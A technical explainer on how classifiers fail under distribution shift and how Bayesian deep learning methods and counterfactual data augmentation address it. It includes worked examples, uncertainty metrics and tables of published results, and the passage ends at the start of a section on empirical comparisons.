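# Bayesian deep learning and counterfactual data augmentation for robustness to distribution shift

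## Why classifiers fail on new data, and what the two methods try to change

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers usually build one by supervised training, in which they collect correctly labeled inputs, adjust the weights (numerical parameters) of a neural network until its outputs match the labels, and then test it on held-out examples from the same source. A high score on that test is a good guide to performance on more data of the same kind, but a much weaker guide to performance on photographs from another camera or scans from another hospital, where accuracy is often far lower. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the inputs the classifier receives in use. Test data are called in-distribution (ID) if they come from the training distribution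 and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

Two methods are meant to prevent this loss. Bayesian deep learning averages the predictions of many networks that fit the training data, rather than relying on one, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of training examples, such as the same animal against a different background, so that the network learns which features to ignore. Both methods address the problem that training data rarely determine which function the network should compute.

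### Many functions fit the same data

Training searches a family of functions for one with low average error on the training set, and usually a great many qualify. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. All three give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the objects were moved, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. A convolutional network could not have learned the position rule,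 because it processes every part of an image in the same way, so the outcome depended on the architecture as well as the data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with similar in-distribution error. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) quantifies underspecification based on the number of ways to fit the data that give different out-of-distribution predictions.

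D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network, a ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Mean accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across the runs. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. A fairer comparison uses only the ordinary test images from classes that ObjectNet shares, where the disagreement rate was about 25%, roughly half the ObjectNet rate.

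It is still unclear how general this is. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts from real applications in *WILDS*, and did not find much extra variation between retrained copies on OOD data. The standard deviation between copies averaged 2.6 points on OOD data and 2.0 on ID data, excluding two datasets that score OOD performance on a small subpopulation. They suggest that training on data from several sources, and choosing models with an OOD validation set, may have reduced the ambiguity.

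Classifiers can also fail because the best ID predictor has to use a misleading feature, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification. One example they cite is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information about the diagnosis, so a network that ignored them would have had a higher ID error. In such a case, all the good candidates rely on the misleading feature, so they may not disagree with one another.

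### Kinds of shift

The simplest kind of shift is corruption of the input, where blur, noise or simulated snow degrades an image without changing its content. The pixelated ImageNet images are an example.

Data from a new source or site can differ in many ways at once. In Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, the task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained a network on patches from several hospitals and measured 93.2% accuracy on further patches from the same hospitals, against 70.3% on patches from a hospital outside the training set. Earlier work suggests that slides from different hospitals vary mainly in staining. However, the new hospital's slides might be harder for any model, so the shift may not explain the whole 23-point gap. Where the data allow, Koh and colleagues therefore compare against a model that was also trained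 on data from the test distribution. On satellite images of land use, that model reached 48.6% accuracy in the worst region, against 32.3% for the model trained without such data.

In the remaining kind of shift, a feature that correlated with the label in training correlates with it less or not at all. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments used to train and test classifiers that detect toxicity. Mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity in the training data, so a classifier can learn to rely on the mention instead of the insult. Koh and colleagues found 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% on the worst group, where each group contains the comments that mention a given identity and have a given label.

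Much of the literature uses the narrower term covariate shift. Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs and p(y|x) the distribution of labels given an input. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a blurred picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. A changed correlation can also be a covariate shift. A photograph of a cow on sand has the label "cow" in any dataset, even if the proportion of cows among sandy photographs has changed. The term does not cover two other situations. One is inputs that belong to none of the known classes, which *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) treats separately. No available label is right for these inputs, so one can only examine the model's confidence. The other is a change in p(y|x) itself, as when hospitals revise the definition of a diagnosis. The old training data contain no sign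 of such a revision.

### Robust and spurious features

A robust feature is a property of the input whose relation to the label stays the same under a given shift. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change. The distinction depends on the shift, so grass would be a good sign of a cow for a camera that never leaves one farm. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) defines a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

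A single shuffled dataset does not supply that expectation. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of photographs from different countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies, but pooling and shuffling the photographs destroys this information.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) submitted photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. They then measured the effect on pictures from wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so photograph a nearly constant background. A network trained at ten locations had an error rate of 19.1% on new pictures from those locations and 41.0% on pictures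 from other locations. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Background scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites, and cropping does not remove those differences.

In medicine, a lay observer may not be able to see the spurious feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It predicted reasonably well until it received scans from other hospitals. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) lists scanners and acquisition protocols among current concerns.

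Larger and newer models still have this problem. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three current ways of training image encoders on pictures with captions. Replacing each picture's background with one from a random class lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points for all three. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) connects the same problem to hallucination, in which a model reports an absent object because its usual surroundings are present.

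### Uncertainty and how to score it

A classifier normally outputs a probability for each class, and its prediction may be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a photograph may be too dark for anyone to name the animal in it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. More data can reduce it if the candidate models make different predictions on that data.

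Accuracy, the share of correct answers, ignores these probabilities. When a correlation changes, researchers often also report worst-group accuracy, since an average can hide a group on which the classifier nearly always fails. Neither number identifies the cause of an error. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of 18 versions of the image-text model CLIP, argues that accuracy is a poor proxy for reliance on backgrounds because it also reflects ordinary confusion between similar classes.

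Three further measures score the probabilities. The log predictive density is the average of log p(y|x) over the test examples, where y is the correct label. Higher is better, and its negative is the negative log-likelihood. It punishes confident mistakes severely. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the version that Ovadia and colleagues use, which divides by the number of classes K, it is

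$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\bigr)^2 ,$$

and lower is better. Some authors omit the division, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the N test predictions into S buckets by confidence and averages the gap in each:

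$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr| .$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in bucket B_s and conf is the mean confidence. If the predictions in a bucket average 0.9 confidence and 70% of them are right, the gap is 0.2. A useless classifier can have a perfect ECE. For example, with equal numbers of cows and camels, a program that outputs 0.5 for every picture has an ECE of zero. The log predictive density and the Brier score avoid this problem because they reach their best possible value only when predictions are perfect. A low ECE on ID data also doesn't guarantee good calibration under shift. Ovadia and colleagues found that adjusting a network's confidence on held-out ID data gave good calibration on the ID test set but poor calibration under strong shift.

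### Two rules for a cow

A small calculation shows what each method does. In this example, every cow in the training set stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and only two rules are possible. The shape rule gives probability 0.95 to the animal whose outline is in the picture. The background rule gives probability 0.95 to "cow" on grass and to "camel" on sand. The remaining 0.05 is each rule's error rate.

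Suppose also that the prior, the weight on each rule before any data, favours the background rule 9 to 1. The figure is invented, but a prior that favours the background is plausible. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) notes that backgrounds tend to have simple features and to dominate the image, and that neural networks are biased towards simple features.

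By Bayes' rule, each training picture multiplies the odds by the ratio of its label's probabilities under the two rules. For every picture in this set, that ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1. The odds are still 9 to 1 after ten pictures, and more pictures of the same kind would not change them. The posterior, which is the distribution over rules after seeing the data, is therefore the same as the prior.

Now comes a cow on sand. Ordinary training with weight decay approximates the MAP solution, the single most probable setting of the weights, which here is the background rule. It gives "camel" a probability of 0.95. The Bayesian model average uses every candidate, weighted by the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, write it for a network with weights w and training data D as

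$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a real network, so practitioners approximate it. With two rules it is a sum of two terms, and "camel" gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. (Rules that never erred would give exactly 0.9.) The average is still wrong, as the MAP solution was, so accuracy has not improved. But the log predictive density for this picture rises from −3.00 to −1.97 and the Brier score falls from 0.90 to 0.74, so the probabilities are better. Confidence is also lower than the 0.95 that the average gives to a cow on grass, where the rules agree. This drop is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but it is small because the prior strongly favored one rule. With even odds, the average would have been 0.5.

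Augmentation changes the odds between the shape rule and the background rule. Suppose someone cuts a cow out of a training picture, pastes it onto sand and keeps the label "cow". This is a label-preserving edit, which changes a spurious feature but not the correct label. The shape rule gives that label a probability of 0.95 and the background rule gives it 0.05, so the picture multiplies the odds in favour of shape by 19. A label-flipping edit makes a minimal change that alters the correct label. Replacing the cow on grass with a camel and relabelling the picture also multiplies the odds by 19.

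| Edited pictures added | Posterior weight of the background rule | Probability of "cow" for a new cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

Averaging thus keeps the competing explanations and shows where they disagree, whereas augmentation adds evidence that rules some of them out. Wilson and Izmailov argue that averaging should matter most for neural networks, because so many different solutions perform well on the data. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that the average assumes one hypothesis is correct and converges on it as data accumulate. In the cow example, this convergence begins only when the data include a picture on which the rules give different answers. Augmentation is also limited, because somebody must know or guess that the background is the feature to edit.

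The correction is also this fast only because the two rules fitted the training data equally well. If the background rule had instead erred on 2% of 1,000 training pictures and the shape rule on 5%, and each rule's stated probabilities matched its error rate, the training data alone would favour the background rule by a factor of about 10 to the power 43. Each edited cow would multiply the odds in favour of the shape rule by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, so it would take 27 of them to make that rule the more probable one. The ink marks are a case of this kind. Averaging gives almost no warning there, because nearly all the posterior weight is on one rule.

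Roder and Schweighofer tested something close to the cow example on real networks, using Waterbirds, a standard test set for spurious backgrounds. It consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto scenes of water or land. Of its 4,795 training images, 240 show a bird against the "wrong" background. A ResNet-50 trained with those 240 images reached 74.9% worst-group accuracy, and one trained without them reached 33.4%. Methods that reweight or rebalance the groups did better than standard training when the 240 images were present and worse when they were absent. One of them, which retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data, fell from 90.7% to 15.1% because the data no longer contained any exceptions to give extra weight to.

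Training on images with automatically swapped backgrounds did not need the exceptions. It scored 13.1 points higher than the next best method, which also edits the images and reached 79.1%. Roder and Schweighofer also tried large pretrained models without further training. On the worst group, CLIP reached 31.5%, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model instructed to ignore the background, reached 70.6%. The comparison favours their method in one respect, because Waterbirds images are themselves collages of birds and backgrounds, so the edits imitate exactly the shift in the test.

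## Approximating a Bayesian average over neural networks

The average in the cow example had two terms, one for each rule. A real network has millions of weights, and every possible setting of them is a candidate. Bayes' rule gives each setting w a posterior density after training on data D:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to all the training labels together. The prior, p(w), is usually a Gaussian centred on zero.

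The numerator is easy to compute for any single w, and *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary training already does so. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, and weight decay adds the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior. If L(w) is their sum over the whole training set, the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)). A setting of the weights whose loss is lower by 2 therefore has about 7.4 times the posterior density.

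The denominator is hard to compute because it sums over every setting of the weights. No formula gives this integral, since a network's output is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because with a million weights and only two trial values for each, the number of combinations has about 300,000 digits. The posterior also has many separate peaks, and studying one carefully gives no information about the others. Some peaks are duplicates, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function, while others correspond to networks that behave differently on new data.

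### Turning several networks into one prediction

The Bayesian model average is an integral over the same settings, and practical methods replace it with a plain average over a manageable number S of networks:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s),\qquad w_s\sim q(w).$$

Here q is a distribution that stands in for the posterior and is easy to sample from. The methods differ mainly in their choice of q.

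Suppose three networks look at the cow on sand and give "camel" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The average is 0.65. To measure how uncertain a two-class prediction p is, one can compute its entropy,

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero for a certain prediction and reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at p = 0.5. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.647 nats, close to the maximum. The three networks' own entropies are 0.199, 0.325 and 0.325, with a mean of 0.283. The difference between the total and this mean is 0.365 nats (0.364 if one subtracts the rounded figures). It measures how much the networks disagree, and researchers use it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The mean individual entropy is the corresponding estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

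If all three networks had given 0.65, the average and the total entropy would not have changed, but the difference would have been zero. All three predictions would then indicate that the picture is ambiguous.

The difference is also known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, computed it for separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found 0.037 on ordinary test pictures and 0.176 on heavily corrupted ones. But the measure's usefulness depends on which networks are drawn from q, since it is close to zero if they all rely on the background.

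### Dropout and variational inference

Dropout is a common safeguard against overfitting. During training, it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero for each input, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off at test time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. In Monte Carlo dropout, one runs the same input through the network T times, with a new random selection each time, and averages the outputs. For a layer with trained weight matrix M, each run uses

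$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z),\qquad z_j\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p),$$

where p is the probability of keeping a unit. So q is a distribution over copies of the trained network with random columns of weights missing. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with a similar layered structure. A network that already uses dropout needs no further training, and the T runs can take place in parallel.

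In one test, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict a value far beyond the data. The network with dropout switched off gave an implausible value with full confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also gave an implausible value, but with a wide error band.

Gal and Ghahramani describe q as highly multimodal because each column of a weight matrix is either kept or set to zero. Zamyatin and colleagues nonetheless group the method with those that explore a single solution. Their grouping is more useful for judging how much the sampled networks can differ, because every sample uses the same trained weights with some columns set to zero.

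Variational inference picks q from a convenient family by making its KL divergence from the posterior as small as possible. The mean-field version gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ to learn. The posterior is unknown, but the same q minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D\mid w)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr),$$

and a program can estimate both terms. The first is small when networks drawn from q fit the data. The second grows as q moves away from the prior, which stops the Gaussians from shrinking to points. At each step, the program draws random noise ε, sets each weight to μ + σε, computes the loss and adjusts both μ and σ by gradient descent. Prediction takes one pass for each sampled network.

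Gal and Ghahramani note that the method doubles the number of parameters and takes longer to converge. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, add that it is hard to train on large architectures such as deep residual networks. Treating the weights as independent also makes the method understate uncertainty. Suppose the true posterior over two weights is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, so that a change in one weight largely makes up for a change in the other. The best mean-field Gaussian then has only 19% of each weight's true variance (1 − 0.9²), because it has to stay inside a narrow diagonal ridge and cannot tilt to follow it.

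### Gaussians fitted to a trained network

The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network. It treats the loss around the MAP solution as a bowl and reads the uncertainty from the bowl's curvature. A direction in which the loss rises steeply is one that the data determine well. The resulting q is a Gaussian,

$$q(w)=\mathcal{N}\bigl(w_{\mathrm{MAP}},\,\Sigma\bigr),\qquad \Sigma=\bigl(\nabla^2 L(w_{\mathrm{MAP}})\bigr)^{-1},$$

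where ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a million weights, this matrix has a trillion entries. The last-layer version therefore fixes every layer except the last at its trained values and applies the formula only to the last one. Daxberger and colleagues stress that one can do this to a network that somebody else trained, even one downloaded from the internet. The calculation does need training data, because the curvature is a sum over examples.

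Prediction is cheap. The last layer is linear, so a Gaussian over its weights makes the logit (the number that a two-class network converts into a probability) Gaussian as well, with some mean m and variance v. The variance is large for inputs whose features the training data barely constrained. A standard approximation gives the averaged probability directly:

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\right)} .$$

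A logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 with no variance and 0.79 with a variance of 10. More variance can't push the probability below 0.5, because the square root is positive and doesn't change the sign of m. So with two classes, the last-layer Laplace method can reduce confidence in a wrong answer but can't correct it. It also can't supply a feature that the lower layers failed to learn.

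SWAG, short for "stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian", fits its Gaussian to the path that training takes. Maddox and colleagues start from a trained network and continue stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, at a high constant learning rate. The weights then wander around the solution instead of settling. At regular intervals, typically once per epoch (one pass through the training data), the program updates a running average of the weights and another of their squares. It also stores the deviations of the last K snapshots from the running average. At the end, it combines them:

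$$q(w)=\mathcal{N}\Bigl(\bar w,\ \tfrac12\bigl(\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The centre, w̄, is the average of the snapshots. The diagonal term contains each weight's variance, and the low-rank term, computed from the K deviations, describes how weights changed together. Both terms include the variances, which is why there is a factor of one half. The approximation requires storing K + 2 vectors, each with one entry per network weight.

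Each prediction requires one forward pass through every sampled network. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales signals with statistics from the training data, one must also recompute those statistics for each sampled network.

Earlier theory had suggested that SGD with a constant learning rate behaves like sampling from a Gaussian posterior. Maddox and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions do not hold for deep networks, so the justification for SWAG is mostly empirical. Along the directions that SGD had explored, the posterior around a solution looked roughly Gaussian, and SWAG matched its shape well.

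### Sampling by following the gradient

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) turns training itself into a sampler by adding noise to each update:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\,\nabla \hat L(w_k)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\varepsilon_k,\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

Here η is the step size and L̂ estimates the loss from a small batch of examples. The gradient moves the weights towards probable values, and the noise keeps them from converging. After a warm-up period, one saves the weights at intervals and uses the saved networks as samples. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, but the run has to be long because successive networks are nearly identical.

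SGLD would sample from the true posterior if its steps were infinitely small, but larger steps introduce error. For example, with a single weight and L(w) = w²/2, the posterior has a variance of 1, but the update above settles at a variance of 1/(1 − η/2), even with exact gradients. That is 1.05 for η = 0.1 and 1.33 for η = 0.5. Small batches add further error, and Maddox and colleagues describe this family of samplers as difficult to tune.

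Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes the step-size error. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is the loss, gives the ball a random push, and simulates its motion in many small steps. The ball's total energy E is the loss plus half the squared momentum. Exact motion would conserve E, so any change in E comes from simulation error. HMC accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(E_old − E_new)) and otherwise keeps the old point. In the long run, the resulting samples follow the true posterior.

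Each small step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs the gradient over the whole training set. If HMC takes 1,000 steps to produce one sample (an illustrative but plausible figure), that sample needs as many gradient calculations as 1,000 epochs of training. By comparison, Zamyatin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 75 epochs. Researchers therefore use HMC mainly as a reference for checking methods that need less computation. Even a more accurate posterior does not guarantee better predictions under covariate shift, as Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*.

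### Deep ensembles and MultiSWAG

A deep ensemble is simpler than any of these. One trains the same architecture M times from different random starts and averages the predictions, so q consists of M equally weighted points. *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, by Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), gives five to ten as the typical number of networks. Training and prediction take M times as much computation as for one network, and storage takes M times as much space.

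A basin is a region of low loss around a solution. Unlike the earlier methods, a deep ensemble is a multi-basin method, because separate training runs normally end in different basins. Dropout, mean-field inference, Laplace and SWAG are single-basin methods, which sample around one solution. In practice, SGLD also usually stays near its starting point.

Wilson and Izmailov combined the two approaches in MultiSWAG, which runs SWAG on several separately trained networks to get Gaussians in different basins, then samples from all of them. Training takes about as long as for a deep ensemble. Prediction takes much more computation, because Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so five basins require 100 forward passes per input. A variant called MultiSWA uses only the centre of each Gaussian and so needs five.

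Ensembles designed to use about as many resources as a single network can lose the disagreement among members that makes an ensemble useful. BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix among all members and gives each member two short vectors that rescale its rows and columns. For four members and a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this takes about 1.01 million parameters, compared with 4 million for four separate matrices. But Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members were nearly copies of one another. On heavily corrupted images, the divergence between members was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for a deep ensemble. Their test used a modest network and a short training run, and the method's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

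### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which introduced deep ensembles, calls the method a "non-Bayesian solution" and presents it as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Ovadia and colleagues also classified it as non-Bayesian.

Wilson and Izmailov disagree. They argue that the goal is an accurate prediction, which is the value of the integral, and that this does not require a faithful approximation of the posterior. Two networks that compute nearly the same function contribute nearly the same term, so adding the second improves the estimate very little. Predictions change only slightly within a basin but can change a great deal between basins, so a few points in different basins may estimate the integral better than many samples from one.

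Wilson and Izmailov also argue that a deep ensemble converges on one hypothesis as data accumulate, as a Bayesian average does, because each member is a MAP solution of the same model. They are answering the objection that ensembles serve a different purpose from Bayesian averaging. Some ensembles do combine models to build a richer model than any single member, and these remain mixtures however much data arrive.

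Their evidence includes a small regression problem for which they computed the average almost exactly by combining 200 HMC chains. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this average than mean-field variational inference did. The variational method was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it did not help.

However, a true Bayesian average weights each basin by its posterior mass, while an ensemble weights its members equally, so the ensemble's result depends on which basins training happens to reach. Logistic regression with weight decay is a simple example of how the two can differ. Its loss has a single minimum, so every member arrives at the same weights and the members' predictions are identical, even with only ten training examples, when the posterior is wide.

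Larger-scale evidence also goes against Wilson and Izmailov's claim. Seligmann and colleagues compared several methods' predictions on CIFAR-10 with those from HMC. Modern single-basin methods came closer to HMC than deep ensembles did, and ensembles of single-basin methods came closer still. This comparison tests the claim directly because it uses predictions rather than weights. Seligmann and colleagues still interpret ensembles as Bayesian, but the frequentist interpretation also remains current, as in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty: A Frequentist Perspective* (2025).

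A deep ensemble is best regarded as a rough approximation to the Bayesian average, with no guarantee of converging to it. As members are added, the prediction approaches an average over the solutions that training tends to find, which may differ from the average over the posterior. Describing an ensemble as approximately Bayesian does not establish whether it is useful under distribution shift.

### Large pretrained models

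Training a large language model five times to obtain an ensemble is out of reach for nearly everyone. Most users instead fine-tune an existing model, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_{\mathrm{pre}}+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA .$$

B is a tall matrix with r columns, A is a wide matrix with r rows, and α is a fixed scale. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 9, the correction has 73,728 parameters instead of about 16.8 million. This makes approximate Bayesian inference computationally feasible, because one can treat A and B as uncertain and everything else as known. The sampled models then share all their pretrained weights, so their disagreement does not reflect any uncertainty about what the model should have learned in pretraining.

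One option is to apply the Laplace approximation to A and B after fine-tuning. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning. It attaches a small random matrix U, 9 by 9 in the main experiments, to each of the two factors. To draw a model, the method samples U from a Gaussian and passes it through a normalizing flow, a learned invertible function that can turn the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. Fixed-size projections then expand U into a full factor, and the method adds a little Gaussian noise. Training minimises a variational objective like the one above, with a data-fit term and KL penalties. If the randomness shrinks to zero, the method reduces to ordinary LoRA.

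The method needs modestly more computation than ordinary LoRA. Lin and colleagues measured 1.23 times the training time, with 4.9 million trainable parameters instead of 4.48 million. Prediction took 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four. Laplace took 1.12 times as long to train but 4.4 times as long to predict, and a three-member ensemble took about three times as long for both. A user who doesn't need uncertainty estimates can merge the average correction into the model with no extra computation.

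To test performance under distribution shift, they fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on OBQA, a set of elementary science questions. They then tested it on two other sets of science questions (ARC-C and ARC-E) and on questions in four professional or academic subjects. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), both in percent.

| Test set | Accuracy: LoRA | Accuracy: Laplace | Accuracy: Bayesian-LoRA | ECE: LoRA | ECE: Laplace | ECE: Bayesian-LoRA |
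|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA (ID) | 77.7 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| ARC-C | 67.9 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 22.2 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| ARC-E | 77.7 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 15.8 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 45.1 | 46.3 | 34.2 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 39.1 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Law | 37.4 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 35.2 | 23.9 | 16.5 |
| Health | 48.3 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 34.2 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

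Both Bayesian methods had much lower calibration error than ordinary LoRA. Laplace was better calibrated than Bayesian-LoRA on the original task, on both sets with a small shift, and on engineering, but worse on the other three subjects. Lin and colleagues suggest that a correction made after training becomes less reliable under a large shift, but the engineering result does not fit that explanation.

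The accuracy differences are less convincing. Bayesian-LoRA beat these two alternatives on five of the six shifted sets, but on law it led them by only half a point and tied with Monte Carlo dropout. On engineering, it was 3.7 points below ordinary LoRA. Variation between training runs could account for a gap of about three points. Lin and colleagues report 44.4% accuracy on engineering with temperature scaling and 41.2% for ordinary LoRA, even though temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one constant and so cannot change its answers.

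A control experiment supports the claim that the learned uncertainty matters on the original task. With the randomness set almost to zero and the flow removed, accuracy was 77.8% and ECE was 9.8%, almost the same as for ordinary LoRA.

### What decides the choice

The table below compares the computing resources each method needs for a network of ordinary size. S is the number of sampled networks (per basin for MultiSWAG), and M is the number of separate training runs.

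| Method | Source of the samples | Training cost | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with random units removed | Unchanged if it already uses dropout | S passes |
| Mean-field variational inference | An independent Gaussian for each weight | Twice the parameters, slower convergence | S passes |
| Last-layer Laplace | A Gaussian over the last layer | One network plus a curvature calculation | About one pass |
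| SWAG | A Gaussian fitted to training snapshots | One network plus further epochs | S passes |
| SGLD | Snapshots of noisy training | One long run | S passes |
| HMC | The true posterior, in the long run | The whole training set at every small step | S passes |
| Deep ensemble | M trained networks | M networks | M passes |
| MultiSWAG | A Gaussian around each of M networks | M networks plus further epochs | M × S passes |

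Limited access to a model often rules out methods before computing requirements do. Someone who can only query a model over the internet can use none of these methods. Someone with the weights but no training data can use Monte Carlo dropout, provided the network has dropout layers. Someone who also has some training data can use the last-layer Laplace method, and someone who can resume training can use SWAG as well. An existing network is also a useful starting point for other methods. Sørensen and colleagues compared nine methods for classifying sleep stages in rodents and started seven of them from networks already trained in the ordinary way.

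If access is not an obstacle, the choice depends mainly on whether computing time is scarcer in training or in use. A hospital that analyses a few hundred scans a day can run five passes on each scan, and may find five training runs more demanding. A camera that must classify thirty frames a second may have time for only one pass per frame, which favours the last-layer Laplace method even when there is plenty of computing time for training.

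Pretraining weakens the case for ensembles. Fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights may finish in the same loss basin, and their predictions will then differ less than those of networks trained from scratch. Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles of fine-tuned large language models could fail, and that a variational method applied to the last layer was much more accurate.

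## How much Bayesian averaging helps under shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published what they believed was the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. It covered seven ways of getting probabilities from a neural network: an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling fitted to held-out ID data, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, versions of these two that treat only the last layer as uncertain, and a deep ensemble of ten networks.

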